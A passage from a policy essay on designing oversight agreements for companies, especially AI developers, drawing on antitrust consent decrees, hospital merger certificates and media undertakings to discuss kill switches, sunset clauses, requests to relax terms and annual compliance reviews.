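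Fried and Reiter find this at both companies whose investors could not remove the guardians. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors' attempt to stop sales in the West Bank cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value, by their account, and the ice cream ended up on sale there permanently. At OpenAI, the dismissal of Sam Altman nearly wiped out the investors, and the most safety-minded researchers eventually left, some of them to start competing companies. Anthropic has avoided anything similar, "perhaps" because a supermajority of its investors could fire the guardians, a power the paper calls a "kill switch".

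Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they don't claim to know whether society is better off with OpenAI's version. So the paper shows at most that an override makes guardians safer for investors. Fried discloses work as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

Even that rests on three companies. Fried and Reiter exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities have much the same interests as other investors, and companies such as Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors. The exclusions are reasonable, but they leave very little evidence. If the override made no difference, and two of the three companies were going to break down anyway, there would be a one-in-three chance that those two would be the ones without an override.

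The companies also had different amounts of time to fail. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before the West Bank decision, and OpenAI's lasted less than five years after the company first took investors. That is two breakdowns in about 26 combined years. At that rate, a company would have about a three in four chance of going three and a half years, roughly the age of Anthropic's trust, without a breakdown, so Anthropic's record so far would be expected with or without a kill switch.

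A more basic objection is that the mission may have been damaged because the guardians had too little protection. In both cases, parties with no formal right to overrule the guardians did so anyway. Unilever arranged the sales over the board's objections, and OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced the directors to retreat. Fried and Reiter could reply that people with enough money or leverage will always find a way around an overseer, and that a formal vote is less destructive than a mass resignation. This is a good reply and probably the best argument for some kind of override.

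The harm to OpenAI's investors was also brief. The company was worth $80 billion three months after the crisis and about $500 billion by October 2025. The paper fairly describes the investors as "endangered."

Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at one or two AI companies do little good, because less scrupulous rivals will take whatever business those companies give up. This may be true, but it is a reason for governments to require overseers at every large AI company. It doesn't help anyone decide whether the overseers should be removable.

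The paper dates from May 2026, before the listing. Public shareholders can no longer remove the trustees through their own votes, so if Fried and Reiter are right, the risk to Anthropic's investors went up in November. The founders and employees own stock too and might protect it, but they could also use the override for reasons unrelated to investors.

### Replacing the members without abolishing the powers

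Fried and Reiter's evidence concerns people who made bad decisions. It supports a way to replace those people, and gives no reason to let anyone remove the oversight itself. An agreement can separate the two:

> (1) Nobody may reduce the overseer's powers without the consent of both the overseer and the public authority named in the Schedule. (2) Outside shareholders and employees, voting separately, may replace the overseer's members if two-thirds of the votes in each group are in favour. Founders and executives may not vote. (3) Each group must vote twice, at least six months apart. Before each vote, the company must publish the reasons and the members' reply. (4) The outside body named in the Schedule, and not the company or its owners, chooses the new members. (5) Without the overseer's consent, the company may not issue, convert or transfer votes in a way that makes these thresholds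 easier to meet.

Under paragraph 5, Anthropic would have had to ask the trust before creating any new stock that made the trust easier to override. Under paragraph 2, the founders could still campaign against the trustees, but they would have to persuade two groups with different interests. Investors would not get the full kill switch that Fried and Reiter describe, because the new trustees might be just as willing to give up profit as the old ones.

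The six-month gap is the most doubtful part. It would protect an overseer against a short panic and give shareholders time to learn more about whether the disputed decision was right. In a crisis like OpenAI's, though, the staff would not wait six months for a second vote, and the overseer's members would probably resign, as most of OpenAI's directors did. Paragraph 4 would matter most then, provided it also covers resignations, because it would prevent the people who forced the members out from choosing their replacements.

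## Setting how long the agreement lasts

If an agreement will expire soon, a firm can wait for it to end instead of amending it. Drafters can choose among four kinds of ending, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Ending | If nobody acts | Who has to make the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The obligation ends | The overseer, if it wants an extension |
| Condition | The obligation continues | The firm, which must meet the condition and usually prove it |
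| Renewal review | The obligation ends | The overseer, which must justify keeping it |
| Termination review | The obligation continues | Whoever wants it to end |

A fixed end date is the simplest option. Judge Fitzgerald (2017), in *United States of America v. DIRECTV Group Holdings, LLC et al*, barred the satellite broadcaster from exchanging sensitive information with rival distributors for five years, unless the court extended the term. With a renewal review, the agreement also ends by default, but someone has to look at the evidence first. Agreements with no end date, such as OpenAI's with California, effectively rely on a termination review.

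A condition requires the firm to make the effort, provided someone else decides whether the firm has met it. Some conditions work against the overseer. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control only "so long as" it holds its special shares.

One-time duties need particular care. The FTC's policy statement in the Federal Register (1995) says that an order to sell a business or revise bylaws has no further effect once the firm has done it. This hardly matters for a sale, which is hard to undo, but a firm could revise its bylaws as ordered and change them back a year later. OpenAI's duty to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board has the same weakness. Requiring the firm to keep the change in place, with wording such as "must appoint and keep", would solve the problem in both cases.

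### Ten years or twenty

Since 1979, the Department of Justice has generally given its antitrust judgments a ten-year sunset (Department of Justice, 2018). It decided that year that perpetual decrees were not in the public interest. Congress had by then raised the penalties for the worst antitrust offences. The department concluded that a new prosecution would deter repeat offenders better than a contempt case under an old decree, as Judge Analisa Torres (2020) recounts in her order ending the Paramount film decrees.

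The FTC's orders usually last longer. Its 1995 policy distinguishes core provisions, which ban conduct that would be illegal for anyone, from supplemental provisions, which add duties that other firms don't have. In competition cases, core provisions last twenty years and supplemental ones up to ten. In consumer protection cases, most provisions of both kinds last twenty years, because the FTC found the two hard to tell apart.

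The FTC argued that an old order can make a company more cautious than its competitors even after the managers who broke the law have left. A consumer group, the retirees' association AARP and a working group of state attorneys general replied that a ban on deceiving customers doesn't go out of date. The FTC partly agreed and said it could reasonably have chosen thirty years for the core provisions in consumer cases.

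These lengths are a poor model for an oversight agreement because the FTC's approach would make the terms that nothing else replaces expire soonest. Conduct that a core provision prohibits is still illegal after the provision expires, but the protection from a supplemental provision ends with it. Nearly everything in an oversight agreement is supplemental in this sense, since no general law gives a committee the right to stop a company's product.

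The FTC's rule for violations is a better feature to copy. If the government sues over a breach while an order is in force, the twenty years start again, unless the court finds no violation. Twitter, now X, had been under an order since 2011. The FTC later accused it of using phone numbers and email addresses, collected for security, to target advertisements, and MLex reports that the order was renewed in 2022. A ten-year order would have expired in 2021, leaving the FTC with no order to renew, though it could still have sought penalties for violations during the term.

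*FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, by defence lawyers at Kelley Drye, argues for shorter terms, partly because violations generally occur in the first few years. That may be true, but overseers probably also look hardest in those years. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex in June 2026 that his staff were reviewing the twenty-year default, and that length should fit "the crime and the risk of recurrence". A long term also guarantees little if the overseer changes its mind. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the FTC has set aside its order against the AI writing tool Rytr.

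### Clearing out old decrees

Both agencies had to decide what to do with orders that had no end date. The FTC (1995) chose to end its old orders automatically after twenty years, "without further notice or proceedings", unless the government had sued over a violation. It thought too few orders were still useful to justify the cost of reviewing each one. The FTC said thousands would end under this rule, starting on 2 January 1996.

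In April 2018, the Justice Department began reviewing nearly 1,300 old judgments that were still open. It assigned each one to a lawyer, who had to work out from court papers, the department's files and public information whether it still protected competition. The department gave the public 30 days to comment before asking a court to end a judgment. Possible reasons for ending one included that the defendants had died or closed, that they had done everything it required, that nobody made the product any more, or that the market or the law had changed.

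By July the Department of Justice was arguing that judgments more than ten years old should end "absent compelling circumstances". It also cited judgments that mostly repeated what the antitrust laws already prohibited. The review now presumed that every judgment without an end date should end, because all of them were more than ten years old.

Courthouse News reported that the Department of Justice moved to end 19 judgments, dating from 1926 to 1981, after no public comment objected. The judgments may have been obsolete, but the lack of objections is weak evidence of that, because few people would be watching for a notice about a case from 1926. By August 2020 the programme had ended nearly 800 judgments, about 60% of the original number, according to the department's *Federal Court Terminates Paramount Consent Decrees*.

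The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Completes Review of ASCAP and BMI Consent Decrees* proposed no changes to the old decrees on two organisations that license music for public performance, and they stayed in force. In *Department of Justice Ends ASCAP/BMI Consent Decree Review Without Action*, Cantrell (2021) reports that Makan Delrahim, the department's antitrust chief, suggested reviewing the decrees every five years.

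### The Paramount decrees

In 1938 the Justice Department sued eight film companies. Five of them owned more than 70% of the best first-run cinemas in the 92 largest American cities. The companies showed new films there first and made most independent cinemas wait. Decrees from around 1950 made the five sell their cinemas. The decrees also banned all eight from "block booking" (licensing several films as a package) and "circuit dealing" (licensing a film to a whole chain at once).

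Torres ended the decrees on 7 August 2020, for sound reasons. The sales had broken up the cartel decades earlier. Distributors no longer released films in stages, and viewers could watch at home. The decrees had never covered Disney, the largest distributor in 2018, or Netflix. General law had also become stronger, because companies now have to report large mergers in advance.

The department had received more than eighty comments, many of them opposed. Cinema owners argued that the decrees set a standard even for companies they didn't bind. Torres answered that antitrust law still applied to everyone. That's fair, but courts now generally judge block booking case by case, so a cinema would have to prove harm from a practice that the decrees had banned outright.

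The department asked for the bans on block booking and circuit dealing to last two more years so that cinemas had time to adapt, and Torres agreed. A wind-down like this makes it easier to defend ending an agreement, because the people who relied on the old rules can prepare for the new ones.

### Comcast and NBCUniversal

When the cable company Comcast took control of NBCUniversal in 2011, regulators worried that it would withhold NBC's programmes from rival distributors, especially new online ones. The Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed more than 150 conditions, according to Axios' *Comcast-NBC merger conditions expire, raising anti-competitive fears*. The FCC's main conditions expired in January 2018. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2011), which contained the Justice Department's conditions, expired on 1 September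 2018, after which only general law limited what Comcast could do.

| Subject | Under the judgment | After it expired |
|---|---|---|
| Online video services | Comcast had to offer them programming on terms equivalent to those of large distributors | It could refuse or ask for more |
| Disputes over terms | An online service could go to arbitration if the department allowed it | The judgment's arbitration was no longer available |
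| Hulu, a streaming service Comcast partly owned | Comcast gave up its vetoes and could not vote its stake independently | It could seek to use its ownership rights again |
| Internet traffic | Comcast could not favour its own video | The judgment no longer prevented this |
| Complaints | Comcast could not retaliate, and sent the department copies every quarter | Both duties ended |

Richard Leon, the judge who approved the settlement, had doubted that the government could monitor and enforce it, according to Next TV's *Judge Enters Comcast–NBCU Final Judgment, With His Own New OVD Condition*. He therefore ordered reports to the court on how it was working, but the end date did not depend on their findings.

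In December 2017 the consumer group Public Knowledge (2017) asked the department to renew the conditions if the harms were still apparent, and to keep them "until the harms subside". The end of the agreement would then have depended on the harms rather than on a fixed date. According to Next TV's *Blumenthal*, Senator Richard Blumenthal also wanted an extension and suggested that the department consider breaking up the company. Comcast said there was "no credible basis" for an extension, and that it had met or exceeded all its commitments for nearly seven years.

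The department let the Comcast judgment expire even though it had sued in November 2017 to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which raised similar concerns about one company owning both programmes and distribution. The expiry ended Comcast's legal duty to report, and the department asked it to report voluntarily instead. On 14 August 2018 Delrahim wrote to Comcast to ask about any plans to change how it handled programming. "We would appreciate your cooperation in keeping us informed," said the letter, which is quoted in StreamTV Insider's *As Comcast's NBCUniversal deal conditions reach their end*.

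That November the American Cable Association (2018), which represented more than 700 small video and broadband providers, told the department that Comcast was a much greater threat to competition than AT&T and Time Warner, and that it wanted an investigation. Next TV's *ACA* quotes Comcast's reply that this was an attempt to gain "leverage in the commercial marketplace". Both Comcast and the small companies, which bought its programmes, had a commercial interest.

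The evidence on Comcast's conduct comes mostly from the years before the conditions expired. Ford, in *A Retrospective Analysis of Vertical Mergers in Multichannel Video Programming Distribution Markets*, compared prices for cable networks before and after the merger and found no systematic increase for Comcast's networks. This could mean that the merger was harmless or that the conditions worked, but it doesn't show what happened after the conditions expired.

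*Revisiting the Comcast NBCU Merger (2022)* argues that Comcast had lost leverage as early as 2014, when DirecTV dropped The Weather Channel until it got a lower price. But the 2011 judgment barred Comcast from using its existing agreements to take part in The Weather Channel's negotiations with distributors. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Comcast would bargain without that restriction.

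There appears to be no comparable study of prices or licensing after September 2018. Comcast had to send complaints to the department, along with twice-yearly lists of who had asked for its programmes, but this duty ended on the same day as the restrictions. The department lost its best source of information just when it needed to know whether Comcast would behave differently. Reporting duties should outlast the restrictions by at least two years.

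### What should happen if nobody acts

The main argument for sunsets is that rules go out of date. The Paramount decrees bound some studios but not their largest competitor, and a company that wants to end an obsolete decree has to pay lawyers to petition the court. Courts and agencies also have to keep old cases open, although a decree that nobody disputes takes very little of a judge's time.

A sunset also gives a company a reason to postpone plans that the overseer would block, and postponing them gets easier as the end date approaches. Restarting the term after a violation, or extending it as the Justice Department did with the ticket seller Live Nation, deters companies from breaking the rules but not from waiting for the agreement to expire.

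When an agreement ends, knowledge is also lost, because the overseer's staff find other work and their successors have to start again if the danger returns. A long agreement doesn't prevent this by itself. The lawyers who reviewed the Justice Department's judgments in 2018 had to reconstruct the purpose of cases older than they were, and a signed baseline would have helped them.

A calculation can help drafters choose whether the agreement should end or continue if nobody acts. Let p be the probability that the danger still exists, H the yearly cost to the public of lacking oversight it needs, and B the yearly cost to the firm of oversight it doesn't need. Ending the agreement costs pH a year on average, and continuing it costs (1 − p)B. Continuing is the better default when p is greater than B/(B + H). If needless oversight costs the firm $10 million a year and missing oversight would cost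 the public $200 million, the agreement should continue by default unless the chance that the danger remains is below about 5%.

For the Paramount decrees, H was low because antitrust law would still apply. H is likely to be much higher where the agreement is the only protection. The calculation also leaves out that a firm usually knows when an agreement has become useless and can ask to end it, while the people the agreement protects may not know that it is about to expire. Both are reasons for a termination review for the overseer's most important powers.

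### Choosing an ending for an AI agreement

A fixed term is harder to choose for AI because models can change enormously within two years, as OpenAI's did between GPT-1 and GPT-3. Even a ten-year agreement could end just as the company's models became most dangerous.

Tying the ending to demonstrated safety can end oversight even sooner than a fixed term would. Suppose that from January 2027 a committee must approve all of a company's model releases. One version of the agreement ends after ten years, and the other ends once outside testers have found no serious danger for three years in a row.

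| What happens | Ten-year version | Safety-test version |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029: every model passes | The committee keeps its power | The agreement ends in January 2030 |
| 2032: the company builds a far more capable model | The committee reviews it | Nobody has to approve it |
| 2034: the company stops building advanced models | The committee has little left to do until 2037 | No effect |
| 2038: the company starts again | Nobody has to approve the new models | Nobody has to approve them |

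The 2027–2029 tests covered the models the company had then, and a pass is weak evidence of how a more capable successor would perform. A passed test should therefore exempt only the model that passed, and the exemption should end if the company retrains that model or gives it new tools. The testers also need to be independent of the company, because the company has a reason to choose easy tests.

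A rule might instead apply only while a company builds models above a certain capability level, measured by computing power or test scores. If the obligation pauses below that threshold rather than ending, this would free the company in 2034 and cover it again in 2038. But developers may find ways to build dangerous models with less computing power, and a test that separates strong models from weak ones today may soon be too easy to tell them apart.

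The Comcast judgment required the company to offer internet speeds of at least 12 megabits per second, and let either side ask the court to change the figure if comparable companies' speeds had generally risen or fallen. An AI agreement could keep its safety tests current in the same way, but only allow changes that make them stricter. Otherwise, if all the leading companies cut their testing to release models faster, a standard based on their average would fall too, when the overseer most needed it to stay high.

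Different parts of an AI agreement should therefore end in different ways. The committee's right to stop a release should continue until a public authority reviews it and publishes reasons for ending it. Detailed rules, such as lists of tests, could expire every two years unless the committee renews them. They go out of date quickly, and the committee could still stop a release without them. Reporting could end on a fixed date, two years after the right to stop a release ends.

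The company would object that it might never escape an open-ended approval right, even if it gave up building advanced models. The company should be able to request a review every three years and get an answer from the authority within six months. If the authority misses that deadline, the company could ask a court to order a decision, but the committee would keep its power in the meantime.

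## Judging requests to relax the terms

A firm that doesn't want to wait for an agreement to end can ask for looser terms. A judge decides requests to change a US consent decree, using tests that the Supreme Court set between 1932 and 2009. No such test applies to a contract, and the overseer may agree to almost anything, so it needs its own procedure for judging requests. Jesse Fried thinks OpenAI, for example, might ask to modify its agreement to help a stock-market listing.

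### From grievous wrong to significant change

In 1920, five American meatpackers accused of monopoly accepted a decree that barred them from selling 144 other products, mostly fish, vegetables, fruit and groceries. Rival grocers were small, while the packers already owned refrigerated railway cars and warehouses across the country. The decree faced years of legal attacks, one of which suspended it from May 1925 to May 1929. In 1930, Swift and Armour asked to modify it because the food business had changed, and a lower court let them sell groceries wholesale.

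Justice Benjamin Cardozo reversed that decision in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Swift & Co* (1932). He required a "clear showing of grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions". He also returned to the two reasons for the ban. The packers could distribute groceries at almost no extra cost, and the government had accused them of using temporary price cuts to drive out weaker rivals. The first reason plainly still held, because the packers were now citing their low costs to argue for being let back in.

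Justice Pierce Butler made the packers' case in his dissent. In 1929 they earned about 1.1% on sales, while a group of competitors earned 2.7%. One packer had sold out and another had gone bankrupt. He argued that selling groceries would spread the packers' costs and lower prices, and that the government could ask for the ban to be restored if they abused their freedom. The last argument is weaker than it looks, because someone would have to keep watching the packers.

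Sixty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test for decrees that reform public institutions, in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). A 1979 decree had promised Boston a new jail with 309 single cells. The number of prisoners grew faster than expected, and a 1985 modification allowed more cells, bringing the total to 453. In 1989, with the jail still unfinished, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells.

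The test has two stages:

1. The party asking must prove a significant change in facts or law. A change in facts may count if it makes compliance much more onerous, makes the decree unworkable, or makes enforcing it harmful to the public.
2. The modification must be "suitably tailored" to that change. It should solve the new problem, and not cut the decree down to the legal minimum.

Inconvenience alone does not justify relaxing the terms. A party that foresaw the change when it signed must also show that it signed in good faith and made a reasonable effort to comply. The U.S. Supreme Court (1992) also referred to changes "beyond the defendants' control", a useful phrase for an overseer trying to determine whether a change resulted from bad luck or from the party's own business strategy.

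The U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Flores* (2009) shifted the emphasis again. A federal judge had found that Arizona's funding for pupils learning English was inadequate, and lower courts then asked whether the state had fixed the funding. The justices held, five to four, that those courts should have asked whether Arizona was now meeting the law's aim by other means, such as better teaching methods and school management. Once a state has a "durable remedy" in place, continuing to enforce the order is improper. Kelley's *Saving 60(b)(5)* describes the decision as a change in favour of state and local institutions.

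| Case | What the party asking must prove | If the original danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| *Swift* | Grievous wrong from new and unforeseen conditions | The request fails |
| *Rufo* | A significant change and a modification that fits it | The request can still succeed |
| *Horne* | A significant change, such as having durably achieved the aim by other means | The party needs some other change to rely on |

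Not all of this reasoning applies to a private company. *Horne* rests heavily on the worry that federal judges were setting budgets for elected officials, and the Court in *Rufo* deferred to local administrators for a similar reason. Goldfarb's *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (1997) found that lower courts were divided over whether the flexible test applied outside institutional reform, for instance to antitrust decrees.

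### How reasonable requests add up

Under *Rufo*, a judge compares each request with the event that prompted it. Neither stage of the test requires the judge to add up how much earlier changes have weakened the decree, so a firm that has five real difficulties in ten years could pass the test five times.

Conditions can change in ways that support either looser or tighter terms, but firms mostly request looser ones. A firm asks for relief when its costs rise. If they fall again, it has no reason to mention it, and the overseer may not know.

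In his *Rufo* dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens argued that the sheriff had to show a change since 1985, because the modification made that year had already accounted for everything before it. This is a good test of whether anything new has happened, since it stops a party from using the same event to justify two modifications. But the overseer should still measure its total loss from the baseline.

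Judge Robert Keeton handled the jail case well when it returned to him. In *Inmates of Suffolk County Jail v. Rufo*, Keeton (1993) agreed that the number of prisoners had grown beyond what anyone expected, but refused the sheriff's request for 197 double cells because it was poorly matched to that growth. The sheriff had not properly explored alternatives, compared their costs or involved the other officials responsible. He later asked for 161 double cells instead.

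In *Inmates of the Suffolk County Jail v. Rufo*, Keeton (1994) provisionally allowed the sheriff to hold two men in each of 100 cells, but only when he needed the space and only if the jail held nobody but the county's own pretrial detainees. Keeton chose 100, about half the original request, because he calculated that 100 extra beds and the usual transfers to other jails would cover even the worst recent overcrowding. He also proposed keeping the case open for five years in case the numbers changed.

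### Ballad Health

In 2018, Tennessee and Virginia allowed two rival hospital systems to merge into Ballad Health, now the only hospital provider for most of the 1.1 million people in its region. Tennessee's permission, a "certificate of public advantage", lasts ten years and depends on a yearly finding that the merger benefits the public. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Terms of Certification Governing the Certificate of Public Advantage* (2018) is the natural baseline. The state has since replaced those terms six times. The department's *Fifth Amended and Restated Terms of Certification* (2025) lists the first five versions, and its *Summary of Changes to the Terms of Certification* (2025) announces the sixth, from July 2025.

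| Term | Change | Reason given | Event or choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Ballad asks in 2022 for a temporary suspension of its price cap | Not stated in the state's log | Unclear |
| Charity care | Tennessee waives the yearly amount for four fiscal years | Ballad partly blames changes in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes | Mixed |
| Several duties | Tennessee suspends them, then writes in December 2021 about resuming them | COVID-19 | Event |
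| Passing score, 2025 | Falls from 85 to 70 out of 100 | To follow the state's rule on such certificates | Choice |
| Weight of hospital quality in the score, 2025 | Rises from 5% to 32% | Part of a general rebalancing | Choice, and a stricter one |
| Quality goals, 2025 | New values, secret until 2027 | None published | Choice |
| Yearly score | Tennessee skips a year | Ballad needs time to adapt to the new measures | Result of the new terms |

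The price terms seem to have held up best. Ballad Health (2022) said that August that the state had found it consistently compliant with its price limits. The Tennessee Department of Health's *COPA Official Correspondence*, a log of letters, records a December 2022 reply to the request about the price cap, but not whether the state agreed.

Ballad's record on charity care was worse. KFF Health News calculated from state documents that Ballad fell about $148 million short over four years, during which it took thousands of patients to court over unpaid bills. HMP Global Learning Network's *Escalating ER Wait Times Raise Concern Over State-Sanctioned Hospital Monopoly* puts the shortfall at about $191 million over five years and says Ballad planned to ask for another waiver. Together, the figures suggest a shortfall of roughly $43 million in the fifth year, up from an average of $37 million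 over the first four. A yearly waiver makes sense for a temporary problem, but this shortfall persisted. Changes in Medicaid may have left fewer patients needing free care, but Ballad chose to sue patients.

KFF Health News' *Ballad Health's Hospital Monopoly Underperformed. Then Tennessee Lowered the Bar* reports that Ballad missed about three-quarters of the state's quality goals over four fiscal years. Ballad's chief executive, Alan Levine, blames the pandemic, and the company says its care has steadily improved. Under the new terms, Ballad can earn up to 20 points just for supplying data, and the state can add or subtract five more.

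The headline is a little unfair in considering only the passing score, since quality now counts for far more. But suppose Ballad earned every other point and again missed three-quarters of its quality goals, all counting equally. Under the old weighting it would have lost fewer than 4 points. Under the new weighting it would lose 24 and score 76, which is below the old passing score of 85 but above the new one of 70. The lower passing score therefore cancels much of the effect of giving quality more weight. Outsiders can't tell whether the goals also became easier.

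The clearest example of accumulation is the limit that protects competing doctors by barring Ballad from employing more than 35% of the doctors in a specialty in certain areas. The state's logs, including the Tennessee Department of Health's *COPA Archives post issuance*, list at least ten approvals of waivers for employed doctors from February 2018 to August 2022. The Tennessee Department of Health (2024) says it grants them if competition won't suffer materially, or "for other reasons supporting patient access to care". Most were probably right, since a town with too few urologists is better off with one who works for Ballad than with none. But each approval covered only one or two specialties, and in January 2025 the state exempted some specialties from the limit.

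Tennessee also got concessions in return. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Summary of Changes to the Terms of Certification* (2025) lists more detailed charity-care duties and a duty to maintain hospitals for ten years, or eight if federal officials reject a funding programme. Preventing closures was a main purpose of the merger, and KFF Health News accepts that Ballad has largely kept its hospitals open. Virginia, which uses a separate agreement and scoring method, has also found a public benefit in every decision it has released.

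The new quality goals become public only a year before the certificate ends in 2028. In spring 2026, Tennessee's legislature sent the governor a bill to dissolve the arrangement. SuperTalk 92.9's *Bill advances in TN that could remove Ballad Health COPA* reports that the bill would keep price restrictions still active in 2028 but end more than 100 pages of other terms. State Representative David Hawk, who voted for the bill, said oversight was still needed "until we have actual competition", according to the Manchester Times' *House passes Ballad Health monopoly appeal, heeds some of the FTC's advice*.

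### The Times and The Sunday Times

Rupert Murdoch's company bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981. The government allowed the purchase without a full competition inquiry in return for undertakings about editorial independence. Independent national directors had to approve the appointment or dismissal of an editor, editors controlled their papers' political opinions, and the two titles had to stay separate. These terms never gave complete protection, and Harold Evans, the editor of The Times, resigned under pressure from Murdoch in 1982.

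In 2019 the owner, by then called News UK, asked for permission to share journalists between the titles. Print sales had fallen and advertising had moved online, which the company could not control. Sharing staff was its chosen response, but the government agreed to the request, which fitted the problem fairly well and left the directors' power over editors in place.

News UK then asked for a complete release, again citing changes in the market, and the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, granted it in February 2022. Stevens's rule would have helped here by requiring News UK to show what had changed since 2019, because the decline of print had already justified that year's change. News UK could point to the pandemic and to competitors that had no such undertakings, but neither explains why an owner should be freer to dismiss an editor. Releasing it only from the duty to keep separate newsrooms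 would have dealt with the financial pressure and kept the directors' approval right in place.

Ministers could reasonably reply that readers now have many more sources of news, so one owner's influence matters less than it did in 1981. Unlike an argument that compliance costs too much, this is an argument that the danger has shrunk, and it deserves an answer based on evidence.

### Dish's mobile network

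When T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, the number of national mobile networks in the United States fell from four to three. The government's remedy was to help Dish, a satellite television company, build a fourth. Dish bought Sprint's prepaid business, including the Boost brand, for $1.4 billion, and could use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own.

| Date | Step | Event or choice? |
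|---|---|---|
| June 2022 and June 2023 | Dish reports covering 20% and then 70% of the population, on time | – |
| 2023–2024 | It gets more time to buy about $3.6 billion of spectrum (radio frequencies) from T-Mobile, then doesn't buy it | Borrowing became dearer, but Dish had chosen to rely on debt |
| September 2024 | The FCC postpones some final deadlines from June 2025 to December 2026 or later, in return for 80% coverage by the end of 2024 | Mostly choice, since Dish had known the deadlines for years |
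| May 2025 | The FCC questions whether EchoStar, Dish's parent, is meeting its obligations | The overseer's choice |
| August–September 2025 | EchoStar agrees to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion | EchoStar's choice, under pressure from the FCC |

Boost's customers would now mainly use AT&T's network, so the remedy would no longer provide a fourth independent network. Each extension was defensible, because Dish had met its main coverage deadlines and strict enforcement might have bankrupted the company that was supposed to compete. But the Justice Department and a court handled the spectrum purchase, while the FCC handled the deadlines, and neither decision required anyone to ask whether a fourth network was still likely.

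In 2024 the FCC did ask for wider coverage in return for more time, but this was a poor exchange because it protected competition only as long as EchoStar kept the network. A better condition would have required EchoStar, before selling the spectrum to anyone else, to offer it to a buyer who would run a fourth network. There might have been no such buyer, but the FCC would have found that out before the remedy failed.

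### A procedure for the overseer

An overseer can take the best parts of these cases and apply them in order.

1. **Ask what has changed since the last concession.** The firm must prove it, and say which part came from outside events and which from its own decisions.
2. **Measure the total loss.** The firm attaches the signed baseline and a list of all earlier waivers, extensions and amendments, including those other authorities granted. The overseer judges the position after the new request against the baseline.
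3. **Ask for an equivalent replacement.** The replacement should protect against the same danger. Boston's 1985 modification did this by allowing a bigger jail only if each prisoner still had a single cell and the space for services grew in proportion.
4. **Set an end date.** The original term returns automatically unless the firm proves its case again.
5. **Publish the request, the decision and the reasons.** If a fact has to stay secret, the overseer publishes when it will be released.

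Suppose an agreement gives an AI company's safety committee 30 days to test each model before release. Two years ago, the committee accepted 25 days because a data-centre fire had delayed a launch, and the period has stayed at 25 days since. The company now asks for 15 days because it has decided to release models twice as often and a competitor has just released a stronger model.

The fire is over, so the committee should first restore the 30 days. The competitor's release is an outside event, but the faster schedule is the company's choice. The request would halve the original period, although it is only a 40% cut from the current one. The committee could agree to 15 days for the next two models if its testers also got access 15 days before each model was finished, with enough computing power to use the time. If the unfinished models were too different from the final ones for early testing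 to make up for the lost days, the committee should refuse to renew the arrangement.

### What refusal can cost

Firms have good reasons to dislike such a procedure. In Boston, keeping prisoners in single cells meant moving some to jails that were further from their families and lawyers and that the sheriff called far worse. In Tennessee, a slow answer to a waiver request could leave patients without a specialist. Keeton also quoted an earlier court's warning that parties will hesitate to sign decrees that bind them "however the future may unfold".

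The distinction between events and choices can also be unfair. Nearly every response to an event involves a choice, and a company that plans ahead may look more responsible for its difficulties than one that waits for a crisis. A company should therefore still be eligible for relief when its difficulties result from its own choice, but it should pay for a full replacement, whereas an overseer might accept a partial one after a hurricane or a pandemic.

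Delay is the easiest of these drawbacks to reduce. The overseer could approve an urgent, reversible change for up to 90 days on brief written evidence, and complete the five steps in that time. A second urgent request about the same term would have to go through the full procedure before it could be granted. Patients would get a urologist quickly, but no one could close a newsroom or sell spectrum while the review was under way.

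## Checking each year what has changed

A firm has to ask before it relaxes a written term, but many changes that weaken an overseer involve no request at all. New investors dilute the overseer's shares, a safety team closes, or the company publishes a second policy alongside the first. An annual review lets the overseer find such changes while there is still time to object. It has four parts:

1. Compare the current documents line by line with the baseline, not with last year's text. The reviewer should also look for new documents on the same subjects.
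2. Test what people do. The reviewer picks some of the year's decisions and traces when the overseer heard about each one, what papers it had, and whether its answer changed anything.
3. Add up the changes to each baseline entry since the agreement began, including those that nobody had to report.
4. Grade the evidence. Compliance is "confirmed" if the reviewer has seen proof, and only "presumed" if nothing suggests a breach but nobody has checked.

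The first part can take little work. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, used a programmers' tool that marks every added or deleted word. It showed no change in 2023 and the deletion of almost the whole text in 2024. Anyone can do this if someone has kept dated copies.

Checking what the firm does in practice takes more work. The sample has to come from the engineers' own records of tests, incidents and releases, because the overseer's records won't include decisions that nobody brought to the overseer. But the sample can be small. If the firm failed to bring one decision in ten to the overseer, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time, and a sample of ten about 65% of the time. The reviewer should always add the year's most serious incidents to the sample.

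An entry that stays "presumed" for two years in a row should lead to a formal request for evidence, so that the grade can't be used to put off checking indefinitely.

### Who can do the review

| Reviewer | What they can confirm | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own staff | What reached the overseer, and when | Incident logs, test records and interviews with engineers |
| A public authority | Notices, meetings and contracts | Power to demand documents, and technical experts |
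| An outside auditor | Whether daily practice matches the text | A workspace inside the company, a sample they choose themselves and a right to publish |
| An advocacy group or journalist | Changes in public documents | Dated copies of every version |

The overseer's staff know the most, but they would be reviewing their own work. A committee that ignored a warning may be reluctant to record it in the yearly check, so an outside auditor should at least check the sample.

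Much of this access already exists at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that the nonprofit has a right to see the PBC's advanced research, models and employees. Outsiders have also begun working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. A review of the agreement would need similar access and would also have to cover what reached the safety committee.

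### OpenAI's first year

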